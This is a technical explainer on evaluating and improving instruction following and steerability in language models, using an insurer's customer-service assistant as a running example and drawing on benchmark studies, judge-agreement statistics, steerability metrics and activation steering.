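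Evaluators usually check requirements about meaning by giving another model the conversation and a yes-or-no question about the reply. Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by having Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same replies from 14 models. On average, the models passed 68.1% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The insurer can therefore use a judge to choose between two models or two system prompts, but a pass rate of 95% means little until the insurer knows how strict the judge is.

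On single verdicts, the two judges that agreed most gave the same answer 94.5% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but around 90% of the criteria passed under any judge, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.945 − 0.85) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of judges had kappas between 0.53 and 0.64, which Xu and colleagues call moderate.

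These figures measure how often the judges disagree, and error may be higher. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 5.5% means their error rates add up to at least 5.5%. The disagreement rate leaves out mistakes that both judges make. To find those, the insurer has to compare the judge with its own trained graders.

Judge error matters most for rare failures. Suppose the assistant makes a promise in 10 of 10,000 replies, and the judge catches all ten but also wrongly flags 3% of the harmless replies. It flags about 310 replies, about 300 of them by mistake. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 3.1%, when the true rate is 0.1%. The insurer can still use the judge to select replies for people to read, as long as those people also read a sample of the replies it passed.

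How the insurer phrases the judge's task also affects the verdicts. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to obey system prompts, cites earlier work reporting that criteria can interfere with one another when a judge assesses several at once. The study ran the judge twice on each reply, once for compliance with the system prompt and once for usefulness to the user. The insurer should also run the two assessments separately, but it should let the compliance judge consider the user's question, which the judge in *HIPO* was instructed to ignore. The reply "Yes, it will" is a promise only if the customer has just asked whether the policy will pay.

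### Ten requirements at once

Suppose a model meets each of ten requirements in 95% of replies. If the failures are independent, it meets all ten in

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

or about 60% of replies. With twenty requirements the figure is 36%. To meet all ten in 95% of replies, the model would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time. The insurer started with only five requirements, but system prompts tend to grow as staff add rules about greetings, languages and opening hours.

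Unless we assume that failures are independent, the rates for individual requirements only loosely limit how often a reply meets all of them. If a model meets each of ten requirements in 95% of replies, it could meet all ten in anywhere from 50% of replies, if no reply has more than one failure, to 95%, if all the failures occur in the same replies.

On the format constraints, all 14 models passed more tasks than they would if they failed each constraint independently, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet, so that failures cluster. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on the plain-language criteria allow a rough comparison for longer lists, where the predicted pass rate is the share of single criteria met, raised to the power of the average number of criteria.

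| Criteria in the task | Average number | Single criteria met | All met, if independent | All met, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 5.1 | 95.6% | 79% | 82.3% |
| 7–9 | 7.9 | 95.6% | 70% | 78.3% |
| 10–14 | 11.4 | 92.4% | 40% | 55.5% |
| 15–20 | 16.5 | 94.6% | 40% | 51.4% |

The last row is based on only 24 tasks. In the row above it, multiplying the pass rates for single criteria underestimates the result by about 15 points, so an operator should grade whole replies and count those that pass everything. Because failures cluster, more replies pass everything than multiplication predicts, but a model that meets more than 92% of single criteria still fails nearly half of the longer tasks. Clustering also makes the failures easier to fix. If one kind of conversation produces most of them, the insurer can hand that kind to staff.

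### What makes models miss instructions

The number of instructions has the clearest effect. The 14 models passed an average of 33.4% of format tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Apart from the two Gemini models, each model's pass rate with three constraints was only about a third of its rate with one, so better models had little advantage in handling added constraints.

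It is less clear whether adding an instruction makes the others harder to follow. In ComplexIF, the share of individual constraints met stayed between 33.4% and 40.1% as their number rose, so the drop in overall success came from having more chances to fail. Selection may partly explain this result, because a task with three constraints was kept only if a strong model had met all three together, which would remove the hardest combinations. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that, for older models, each instruction did become harder to follow as more were added. The two benchmarks in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) keep the task the same and change only the number of instructions, so a harder task can't explain a lower score.

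In ComplexIF, conversation length had no detectable effect on instruction following between four and ten turns. Models satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply. Performance does seem to decline in longer conversations. Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy fell as the conversation grew, and fell most when the user kept adding constraints. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two more benchmarks that showed a decline as the context grew longer and the instructions more complex. Most of the insurer's chats will end within ten turns, but a customer who pastes in policy documents and returns to the same conversation for a week may well exceed the lengths tested in ComplexIF.

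Rewording a prompt can change the result even when the meaning stays the same. Zhu and colleagues showed this for tone and directness in their device-control experiments. IFEval++, which Xu and colleagues cite, altered the prompts in IFEval and found that scores dropped by different amounts for different models. A neighbouring sentence can also change the result. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) examined prompts that give a word a new meaning and then add one sentence that uses it. The models' behaviour depended on how that sentence related to the new definition. An insurer could run into this if its system prompt defines "claim" as a request the customer has already filed, then uses the word in its everyday sense two lines later.

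Reasoning mostly helps. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B passed 12.7% of the format tasks at its low reasoning setting, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. But reasoning also makes replies longer. The Qwen3.5 models wrote between 5,300 and 6,100 tokens per reply with reasoning on, compared with about 700 with it off, and a customer waiting in a chat window would notice the delay. When Xu and colleagues made Qwen3.5 9B always choose the most probable token, its reasoning fell into loops and used up the whole 32,000-token limit on 72.9% of the tasks. With the developer's recommended sampling settings, this happened on 2.1%. An operator who makes the model always choose the most probable token in order to get more uniform replies could therefore get no reply at all.

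### When earlier replies set the wrong pattern

A language model learns to continue patterns during its original training and to follow instructions during later training. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests what models do when the two conflict. In each conversation, the first user message told the model to behave in a certain way for every question, for example to answer each one with "USA". The researchers then inserted between 1 and 50 prewritten question-and-answer turns in which the assistant always did something else, such as answering "EU". Finally, the model itself answered a new question, either following the instruction or continuing the pattern.

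The experiment covered 13 models. Five versions of it required a fixed output, such as "USA". The other eight required real work, such as translating into Russian when the earlier turns had translated into French, or writing casually after a run of formal answers. Each model had 420 trials per version, with 35 sets of questions at each of twelve pattern lengths.

Averaged over all lengths, Llama 3.3 70B followed the fixed-output instructions in 99% of trials and Qwen3 235B in 1%. The mean across all models was 27% for the fixed-output instructions and 43% for the versions with real work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49% and 67%, respectively. General ability did not explain the fixed-output results, which did not correlate significantly with IFBench or with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. For the versions with real work, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of statistical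 significance.

Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the fixed-output instruction in 87% of trials when the output agreed with its training ("I love being helpful", "The earth is round") and in 6% when it did not ("I hate being helpful", "The earth is flat"). Most models showed a much smaller gap, and some showed none. Still, a test that uses only instructions that agree with a model's training could badly overstate how well the model follows instructions that conflict with it. For the insurer, the conflicting instruction is probably the ban on telling a distressed customer that the policy will pay.

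Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 57% to 92% on the versions with real work, and Hermes-4 70B's from 4% to 60%. In some trials, Hermes reached the right answer in its written reasoning but still continued the pattern in its reply. Asking a model in advance what it will do does not replace testing it. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 13.8% of trials but followed it in 93.1%.

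Camassa and Shiller acknowledge that the set-up is artificial, because they wrote the disobedient turns themselves, whereas a deployed assistant has to make the first mistake on its own. But the result may explain why ComplexIF found no decay over ten turns. In Xu and colleagues' case study, a format task, the earlier replies had obeyed the rules, so they set a pattern consistent with the instruction. If this holds more widely, the length of a conversation matters less than whether it already contains a failure. An assistant that has slipped into legal prose three times would then be more likely to do it a fourth time. The insurer's software could score each reply before adding it to the history and leave out the ones that fail.

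Camassa and Shiller ran a follow-up experiment on three models to find out why real work held up better than fixed outputs. A task that required the model to read each question but answer only "science" or "humanities" was about as fragile as the fixed outputs. Free text on a topic unrelated to the question held up as well as real work or better. Varied output therefore seems to protect a model. If the insurer's model labels every message in one continuing conversation as "claim", "complaint", "refund" or "other", nine "other" labels in a row could make it more likely to label the tenth message "other" too, even if that message is an angry complaint. It would be safer to label each message in a fresh request that does not include the earlier labels.

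### What a high public score leaves out

Public scores help operators shortlist models. The 14 models ranked similarly on the two halves of ComplexIF, with a correlation of 0.92, so a model that is poor at format rules is unlikely to be excellent at the rest. However, operators should not treat a score as the rate at which a model will meet their own requirements.

IFBench sorts its constraints into counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and a custom category. A model can satisfy all of them and still mislead a customer on a matter such as water damage.

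Developers can also use the programs that grade a benchmark to train a model, by rewarding it whenever its response passes the check. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with an eight-billion-parameter model, using the IFEval constraints and 29 new ones. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2. On IFBench, whose constraints it had not seen, its score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, so it still failed more than half the time. In another experiment, they trained on one range of numbers and tested on a different one, for instance a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and fewer than 20 in the test. Scores were lower than when the ranges matched, because what the model had learned was partly tied to the particular values.

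Such training is common. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) describes training prompts that each contain one to six constraints, drawn from 26 types that a program can check. The public tests use very similar prompts, so a high score may reflect practice.

Training a model to follow constraints can also distort its behaviour. After the training that raised its IFEval score to 92.2, Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general reply quality. They found that models trained this way tend to prioritise the constraint over the task. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, most models write a usable recipe but break the rule, while these models tend to follow the rule at the recipe's expense. The insurer would see the same fault if a reply reached grade 7 by leaving out the exclusion for unoccupied homes.

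### Building the insurer's own test

The insurer should begin with real customer questions, taken from emails and telephone notes with the personal details removed. Pyatkin and colleagues drew the IFBench prompts from real user conversations that had not been released. The insurer should likewise keep its questions private so that no developer can train on them.

Each question needs a list of requirements and a grader for each requirement. For "My pipe burst while I was in Spain, am I covered?", a program computes the reading level, people or a checked judge decide whether the reply promises payment, and the tool log shows whether the assistant opened the right policy. Before using the question, a member of staff should write a reply that passes every grader. If nobody can, the requirements conflict or a grader is faulty. Graders also need retesting after every change. When Xu and colleagues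 updated their checking programs, the reference answers for three tasks no longer passed.

The set should cover different kinds of rule. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels each of its 642 constraints as a requirement, a prohibition or a conditional requirement, and also by whether it goes with or against the model's default behavior. The rule about passing complaints to a human is conditional, so the set needs both angry messages that are complaints and angry messages that are not. The payout ban probably goes against the default. Staying polite goes with it, so the model will score well on politeness in any test.

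To find out why a requirement fails, the insurer can run the same question several times and change one thing each time:

| Version of the test | What a change in the pass rate points to |
|---|---|
| Full system prompt, question asked first | The baseline for the other versions |
| Same prompt without the payout rule | How much the rule adds to the model's default behaviour |
| Payout rule alone, all other rules removed | The cost of having many rules |
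| Payout rule reworded in three ways | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Question asked after 10 and after 30 correct replies | The effect of length |
| Question asked after three replies that hint at payment | The pull of earlier mistakes |
| Reasoning switched on | Whether better compliance is worth the wait |

The version without the rule is easy to forget. If 97% of replies contain no promise with the rule and 96% contain no promise without it, the rule has almost no effect, and the insurer should rewrite it or move the safeguard into software. If the rate drops only after replies that hint at payment, rewording the rule may not help much, and it is better to keep such replies out of the history.

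## Measuring steerability: direction, amount and side effects

Pass or fail suits a requirement such as the refund limit, but reading level, tone and length vary by degree. Suppose the insurer compares two system prompts, and with each, 80% of replies score at or below grade 7. The failing replies score between 7.1 and 7.5 with one prompt and around 12 with the other. Asking for slightly plainer language would probably fix the near misses, while replies at grade 12 suggest that the instruction had no effect. The insurer can't choose between repairs using the pass rate, because it is the same for both prompts.

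A calibration test gives more information. The insurer requests several reading levels for the same questions and plots the level delivered against the level requested. Take the earlier example of a model that returns a 9 when the insurer asks for 6 and an 8 when it asks for 4. If other requests fall on the same straight line, then

level delivered = 6 + 0.5 × level requested

The model moves in the right direction but only half as far as it should. To get grade 7, the insurer would have to request grade 2. To get grade 6, it would have to request grade 0, which no writer could aim for, so the insurer would need to do something other than request a lower grade.

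Even a perfect line covers only one property, so a measure of steerability also has to cover properties the request did not mention. For example, the assistant might reach grade 6 by adopting a chatty tone that is wrong for a customer whose kitchen has just burnt down.

### Source, goal and output as points

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026) proposed a way to measure direction, amount and side effects together. It treats a text as a point whose coordinates are its measured properties. Each property has its own measure, scaled so that 0 is the low end of ordinary texts and 1 the high end. For reading difficulty, 0 corresponds to a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 2.8 and 1 to a grade of 12.9.

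Three points describe a request to rewrite a text. The source z₀ is where the text starts, the goal z* is where the user wants it, and the output ẑ is where the model puts it. With ‖ ‖ for the straight-line length of a vector, the measures are:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = (length of the part of z* − ẑ that lies along the requested direction) ÷ ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (length of the part of z* − ẑ at right angles to that direction) ÷ ‖ẑ − z₀‖

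Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the movement perpendicular to the requested direction as a share of the actual change. All three measures are 0 for a perfect rewrite.

Suppose the insurer has a draft reply and wants it plainer but no more casual. Let the first coordinate be plainness and the second casualness, which are Chang and colleagues' scales for difficulty and formality turned upside down. The draft is at (0.5, 0.5), the goal is (0.7, 0.5), and the model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7). Then

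steering error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22

miscalibration = 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5

orthogonality = 0.2 ÷ √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.89

The draft had a reading level of grade 7.9, the insurer asked for 5.8 and the model's reply scored 6.8. The reply became plainer by only about half the requested amount, and it also became casual, which the insurer had not asked for. The insurer's specification allows anything up to grade 7, so a pass-or-fail test of reading level would have accepted the reply.

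Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the change requested and the change made, here about 63 degrees. Because it is a ratio, it can be high even when the model hardly changes the text. A rewrite that moves 0.01 in the requested direction and 0.03 sideways has an orthogonality of 0.95, though no reader would notice either change. A model that returns the text untouched has no side effects and a miscalibration of 1. The insurer should always look at orthogonality together with the other two figures.

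Orthogonality also measures more than side effects when a request names several properties. Suppose the insurer asks for a reply that is 0.2 plainer and 0.2 shorter, and gets one that is 0.4 plainer and no shorter. Miscalibration is 0, because the excess plainness offsets the missing reduction in length along the requested direction. Orthogonality is 0.71, although no unmentioned property has changed. An operator who wants to know what went wrong should therefore record the change in each property as well as the combined figures.

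### How far the models missed

Chang and colleagues tested this on 64 source texts, drawn from news articles, Reddit posts, English novels and television recaps. They paired each text with 32 goals, which made 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three of four properties (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) by between 0.1 and 0.7 and leave the fourth unchanged.

The test uses texts and goals chosen to cover the whole space evenly. People often ask for longer, more formal text but rarely for shorter, more formal text, so a test built from chat logs would mostly measure the common combinations. An insurer could easily need a rare one, such as a letter about a rejected claim that has to be brief, plain and formal.

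The prompts used ordinary words, as in "make this slightly more formal", with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Because "slightly" could mean 0.12 or 0.18, the researchers sorted the requested and delivered changes into the same bands before comparing them. Some miscalibration may still reflect different interpretations of "much". An insurer that gives a target grade avoids that ambiguity, though the model still has to produce text at that grade.

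Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the level of every property at random. Spread evenly over four properties, an error of 0.452 would be about 0.23 on each, which is more than two school grades on the difficulty scale. The model's median orthogonality was 0.718, an angle of about 46 degrees from the requested direction, so a typical rewrite moved about as far sideways as it did in that direction. Some of that sideways movement will have been changes to the requested properties in the wrong proportions.

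Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Orthogonality hardly improved in any model family. All the models date from 2025 or earlier (OpenAI's newest general model in the test was GPT-4.1), and developers have since replaced most of them. The insurer therefore can't apply these figures to a model it might rent today. But since using a larger or newer model did little to reduce side effects in the test, the insurer shouldn't assume that the problem is solved in today's models. Chang and colleagues published their code, so the insurer can run the test itself.

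Much of the error came from properties that move together. When a request concerned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make informal, easy texts more formal as it made them harder. Its steering error was 0.404 when a prompt asked for both properties to move in the same direction and 0.535 when it asked for opposite changes. An insurer might need opposite changes to make a letter to a bereaved customer plain but formal. Difficult texts are often formal in ordinary writing, but a small follow-up analysis suggested that the model was at least partly responsible for the error, because the pattern of unrequested changes differed from the correlations in the source texts.

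The readouts set a limit on these findings. The formality score counts parts of speech:

formality = (% nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles − % pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections + 100) ÷ 2

The formula would score a rude note full of nouns as formal. When the researchers asked a small language model which of two versions was more formal, its answer agreed with the formula in 73% of pairs. Agreement was 84% for length and 67% for variety of vocabulary. The insurer should check the formality score against the opinions of people who answer customers for a living before relying on it.

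### Better wording, more drafts or more training

An operator's easiest option is to rewrite the prompt. Chang and colleagues tried several wordings on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their baseline named the properties to change and forbade any other change, even if the result sounded awkward. Replacing that prohibition with concrete advice, such as combining short sentences or avoiding contractions, lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe under every wording. The prohibition reduced them slightly, but it also made the requested changes smaller.

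The operator can also ask for several drafts and keep the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. With four drafts per request, the small Llama's median steering error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one, so the small model could evidently write better rewrites than it usually did. Each further doubling of the number of drafts lowered the error by at most 0.031, so the five doublings from 4 to 128 drafts could not have brought it below about 0.25. At 128 drafts, the operator would also pay for 128 replies for each one sent.

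This method needs a measure that a program can compute while the customer waits. Reading level qualifies, and generating four drafts of a short reply may be practical. The program should also score formality and check for missing conditions. Otherwise it will select whichever draft got a low reading grade by leaving out an exclusion.

An alternative to searching for good rewrites is to fine-tune the model so that it produces them more often. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a training request, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It used the same small Llama but covered only two properties, reading difficulty and formality, and each request asked for a change in only one. The means below therefore can't be compared with the medians from the larger test.

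| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 drafts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

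Training on the whole error beat 128 drafts from the untrained model. Almost all of the improvement was in the amount of change, and side effects got slightly worse. The untrained model's orthogonality was low partly because it simply copied the source in 13.2% of requests, which it stopped doing after training. Operators who train on a single readout risk making other errors worse. When the reward covered only the amount, side effects more than doubled. When it covered only side effects, the model missed the requested amount by more than the amount itself.

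The trained model also handled opposite requests almost as well as matching ones. The gap in orthogonality between them shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because orthogonality on the easier, matching requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite requests it improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the two properties separately, but that may be too optimistic given how little the opposite requests improved.

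When asked to make a news text less formal, the model trained on formula-based scores replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and filled the text with adverbs and interjections. The formality score dropped by 17.3 points, as requested, but the fillers lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. An insurer that trained its assistant on a formality score might get replies that customers wouldn't believe came from an insurance company.

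### When people do the steering

In those experiments a program wrote the prompts. An operator's prompts come from people, who have to put what they want into words, look at the result and try again. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how well they manage. If a user's satisfaction has a numerical value, the shortfall splits into two parts:

best possible result − result achieved = (best possible result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result achieved)

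The first bracket is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate the second, the researchers had a model produce an output, showed it to a person and asked them to get the same model to produce it again. The model could certainly produce the target, so every miss was a failure of steering.

Most of the study concerned image generators. Participants had five attempts to match each of 554 target images from ten models, and other people rated the results. The raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers then had a language model reword each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or the image produced. With the same number of attempts, this blind rewording achieved 52% of the improvement that participants made between their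 first and best attempts.

The part on language models was small and used models from before 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and participants had five prompts to turn the original into the rewritten version. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results. They preferred the last attempt to the first about half the time, so there was no clear evidence that repeated prompting helped.

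The task was harder than an operator's in one respect, because participants could not use words that appeared only in the target headline. The insurer can paste an example of a good answer into its system prompt. It also doesn't need one exact sentence, since any plain, correct and polite reply will do. But the blind rewording is worth copying. If the insurer's staff have spent three weeks refining a prompt, they can have a model reword the first version twenty times at random, then test those versions and the refined prompt on the same questions. If the best of the twenty does as well as the refined prompt, the staff's gains have mostly been luck, and the insurer could leave the rest of the search to software.

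In another experiment, participants chose between image variations that the software suggested, instead of describing what they wanted. The average improvement from first to last image was more than twice that from rewriting prompts. The researchers had trained a policy to make these suggestions, on one small image generator. For text, the equivalent would be showing a claims manager two versions of a reply and asking which is closer to what the insurer wants. Claims managers are used to that kind of judgement, but few have practice describing a tone to a machine.

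Vafa and colleagues also point out that making a model worse can easily raise its steerability. A model with a single possible output is perfectly steerable, because anyone who wants that output will get it. The insurer will face a mild version of this tradeoff whenever it considers replacing freely written replies with a set of approved paragraphs.

### Steering from inside the model

An operator with access to a model's weights can also use activation steering. A language model computes in a series of layers, each passing its activations to the next. Activation steering adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the activations at one layer.

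Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes a common method, contrastive activation addition. The operator collects pairs of texts that share a question x but have different answers. One answer, y⁺, shows the wanted behaviour and the other, y⁻, shows its opposite. The insurer might pair a plain answer about burst pipes with the same answer in legal prose. The model reads both texts, and software records the activations a at a chosen layer. The steering vector s is the average difference over n pairs:

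s = (1/n) × sum of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

While the model writes a reply, the software replaces the activations a at that layer with

a + λ × s

at every step. The number λ is the steering strength. A strength of 0 leaves the model as it was, and a negative strength pushes it towards the opposite behaviour. Whatever the pairs have in common apart from the intended difference cancels out in the subtraction, and whatever else differs between them ends up in the vector. If the insurer's plain answers are also shorter than the legal ones, the vector will probably shorten replies too.

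Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model with 32 layers, and built each vector from 250 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, which make the effect easy to measure. Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The measure m is the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the unwanted one. This difference equals the logarithm of the odds of the wanted answer over the unwanted one. Following earlier work by Tan and colleagues, Braun averaged m over the test questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and used its slope as the steerability score. With a slope of 2, each added unit of strength would typically multiply the odds of the wanted answer by e², or about 7.4.

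This slope is similar to the calibration line for reading level, because both relate the size of a push to the size of the response. Here, though, the push is a number inside the model instead of a request in words. The slope covers only one property and does not measure side effects.

The average effect also hides variation between questions. If one vector raises m by 1 on each of 100 questions, and another raises it by 2 on 75 questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 25, both have an average effect of 1, but the second moves a quarter of the questions the wrong way. Braun therefore also records the share of inputs on which steering lowers m, known as the anti-steerable share. Tan and colleagues, whose 2024 results Braun summarises, found that a significant portion of inputs behaved like this, and that some behaviours hardly responded to steering at all. Part of the cause was that the models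 favoured particular answer letters. The vectors also worked less well when the researchers changed the surrounding prompt. An operator has to expect this, since it will keep editing its system prompt after computing the vector.

### From a general tone to an exact phrase

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that measures how finely such methods can control a model. It covers 72 target behaviours in language features, sentiment and personality, at three levels of detail. The coarsest level specifies what to express, such as more redundancy. The middle level specifies how to express it, such as by restating each point immediately in other words. The finest level requires an exact form, such as a bracket that opens with "i.e.". A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, for following the user's instruction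 and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, which is low if any of them is low.

The results for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, show the pattern. Each figure averages the scores for the three domains.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
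| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Steering vector from average differences | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Steering vector trained on the examples | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The vectors worked as well as the prompts at the coarsest level, but at the finest level the vector computed from average differences was no better than leaving the model alone. Prompting stayed near 3 throughout, so the loss of control with finer detail is specific to activation steering. That is plausible, since a prompt can ask for an exact phrase in a few words, whereas an average over many texts blurs what is particular to each. The two other models tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

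Raising the strength setting at first made the target behaviour more pronounced, but beyond a certain point the replies became less fluent and followed the user's instruction less well. Xu and colleagues found the best overall scores at moderate strengths. They tested only single questions with one target behaviour at a time, whereas the insurer has five requirements and customers who send follow-up messages.

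In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mapped this trade-off on a much larger scale. They steered three small models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) towards 150 behaviours on 50 prompts at many strengths, and collected 1.4 million replies. A judge model classified each reply as under-steered (the behaviour is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer answers the question coherently). In their example of over-steering, a request to add emojis to an explanation of machine learning produced little except emojis.

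Between 11% and 23% of replies across all the strengths tried were successful, depending on the model and the method. An operator who tuned the strength would do better, because many of those tried were unsuitable, but the overall success rate was low at every strength. The useful range differed between behaviours, and for some, a small increase took the model straight from under-steering to over-steering. Surface features such as capital letters or emojis had the lowest success rates, at 7% to 15%, which agrees with the SteerEval results.

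### Predicting whether a vector will work

Finding the right strength by trial means generating and grading thousands of replies, so several researchers have looked for signs they can check beforehand. Braun found that a vector works more reliably when the individual pairs differ in similar directions, since the average of dissimilar differences represents none of them well. It also works more reliably when the activations for wanted and unwanted answers form well-separated groups along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple a model of how a behaviour is represented.

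Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, reduced the idea to a ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖s‖² ÷ (variance of the wanted activations + variance of the unwanted ones)

Across six models and 38 sets of questions, this ratio correlated with the steerability slope at r = 0.76, accounting for about 58% of the variation. The correlation held when the study controlled for layer or question set. An operator could compute the ratio from its example pairs before steering any replies, and drop behaviours with a low ratio. But the study used only multiple-choice questions, and it did not test whether raising the ratio, for example by choosing cleaner pairs, would improve steering.

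The effect of steering also depends on the layer where it is applied. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) passes each layer's activations directly to the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. A layer's linear accuracy is the share of prompts for which this gives the right word. For 24 matched pairs of concepts, a concept's highest linear accuracy across layers predicted how strongly steering could change the answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 over five models. In one demonstration, steering at the recommended layer changed answers of "London" to "Paris", while steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect.

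Those correlations depend on the matching. When Billa compared five concepts that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. An operator's requirements differ from one another at least that much. The method also covers only one-token answers, so it would suit a "claim" or "complaint" label better than a plain style throughout a whole reply.

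Fan and colleagues predict the outcome after the reply has begun. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, run the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compare the activations at several layers. A classifier then predicts whether the full reply will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. On behaviours absent from its training data, its macro-F1 score was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. This score accounts for missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three outcomes. They used the predictions to find good steering strengths with a fraction of the usual computation. In a live product, the same check might let the insurer abandon a bad reply before the customer saw it, but it would also discard some good replies and let some bad ones through.

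### Fine-tuning compared with activation steering

Fine-tuning comes in several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the operator supplies questions with the replies it wants, and training makes such replies more likely. In preference training, the operator supplies pairs of replies and marks the better one in each pair. Reinforcement learning needs only questions and a scoring program. All of these can use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Chang and colleagues used a fairly large addition, which trains about 2.1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

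Access to the model is the first constraint, since the customer of a closed model can at most buy fine-tuning. With an open-weight model, the insurer can use either method if it has the hardware and someone who understands the software.

Making a steering vector takes far less compute than training the model. For Braun's 250 pairs, the model processed 500 short texts. In Chang and colleagues' training run, one pass over the 3,072 requests, with 64 rewrites for each, generated about 197,000 texts. Searching for a good steering strength narrows the gap, because every candidate setting needs its own batch of replies. Fan and colleagues tried 45 strengths on 50 prompts for one of their methods, which took 2,250 replies per behaviour and model. Once either method is in place, generating a reply takes about as much compute as before.

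| Means | Who can use it | Main cost | Weakness in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Any operator | Staff time for writing and testing | Side effects remain |
| Best of several drafts | Any operator whose readout a program can compute | Several replies for each one sent | Gains slow down quickly |
| Fine-tuning | Operators of open-weight models; others if the developer offers it | Training data and computing time | Faults in the scoring formula become habits |
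| Activation steering | Operators of open-weight models | Example pairs and the search for a strength | Uneven effect; poor control of exact wording |

Fine-tuning and steering vectors have different side effects. Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior in every conversation, including kinds that the training data never covered. Pyatkin and colleagues' model, for example, lost general quality as it got better at following constraints. A steering vector acts only while the software adds it, so the insurer could use one for questions about policy wording and switch it off for complaints. At moderate strength, the damage to other abilities can be small. In earlier tests that Braun cites, a strength of 1 in either direction lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by a couple of percentage points, while large strengths made the writing visibly worse. Neither the vector nor the trained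 weights can be transferred to a different model.

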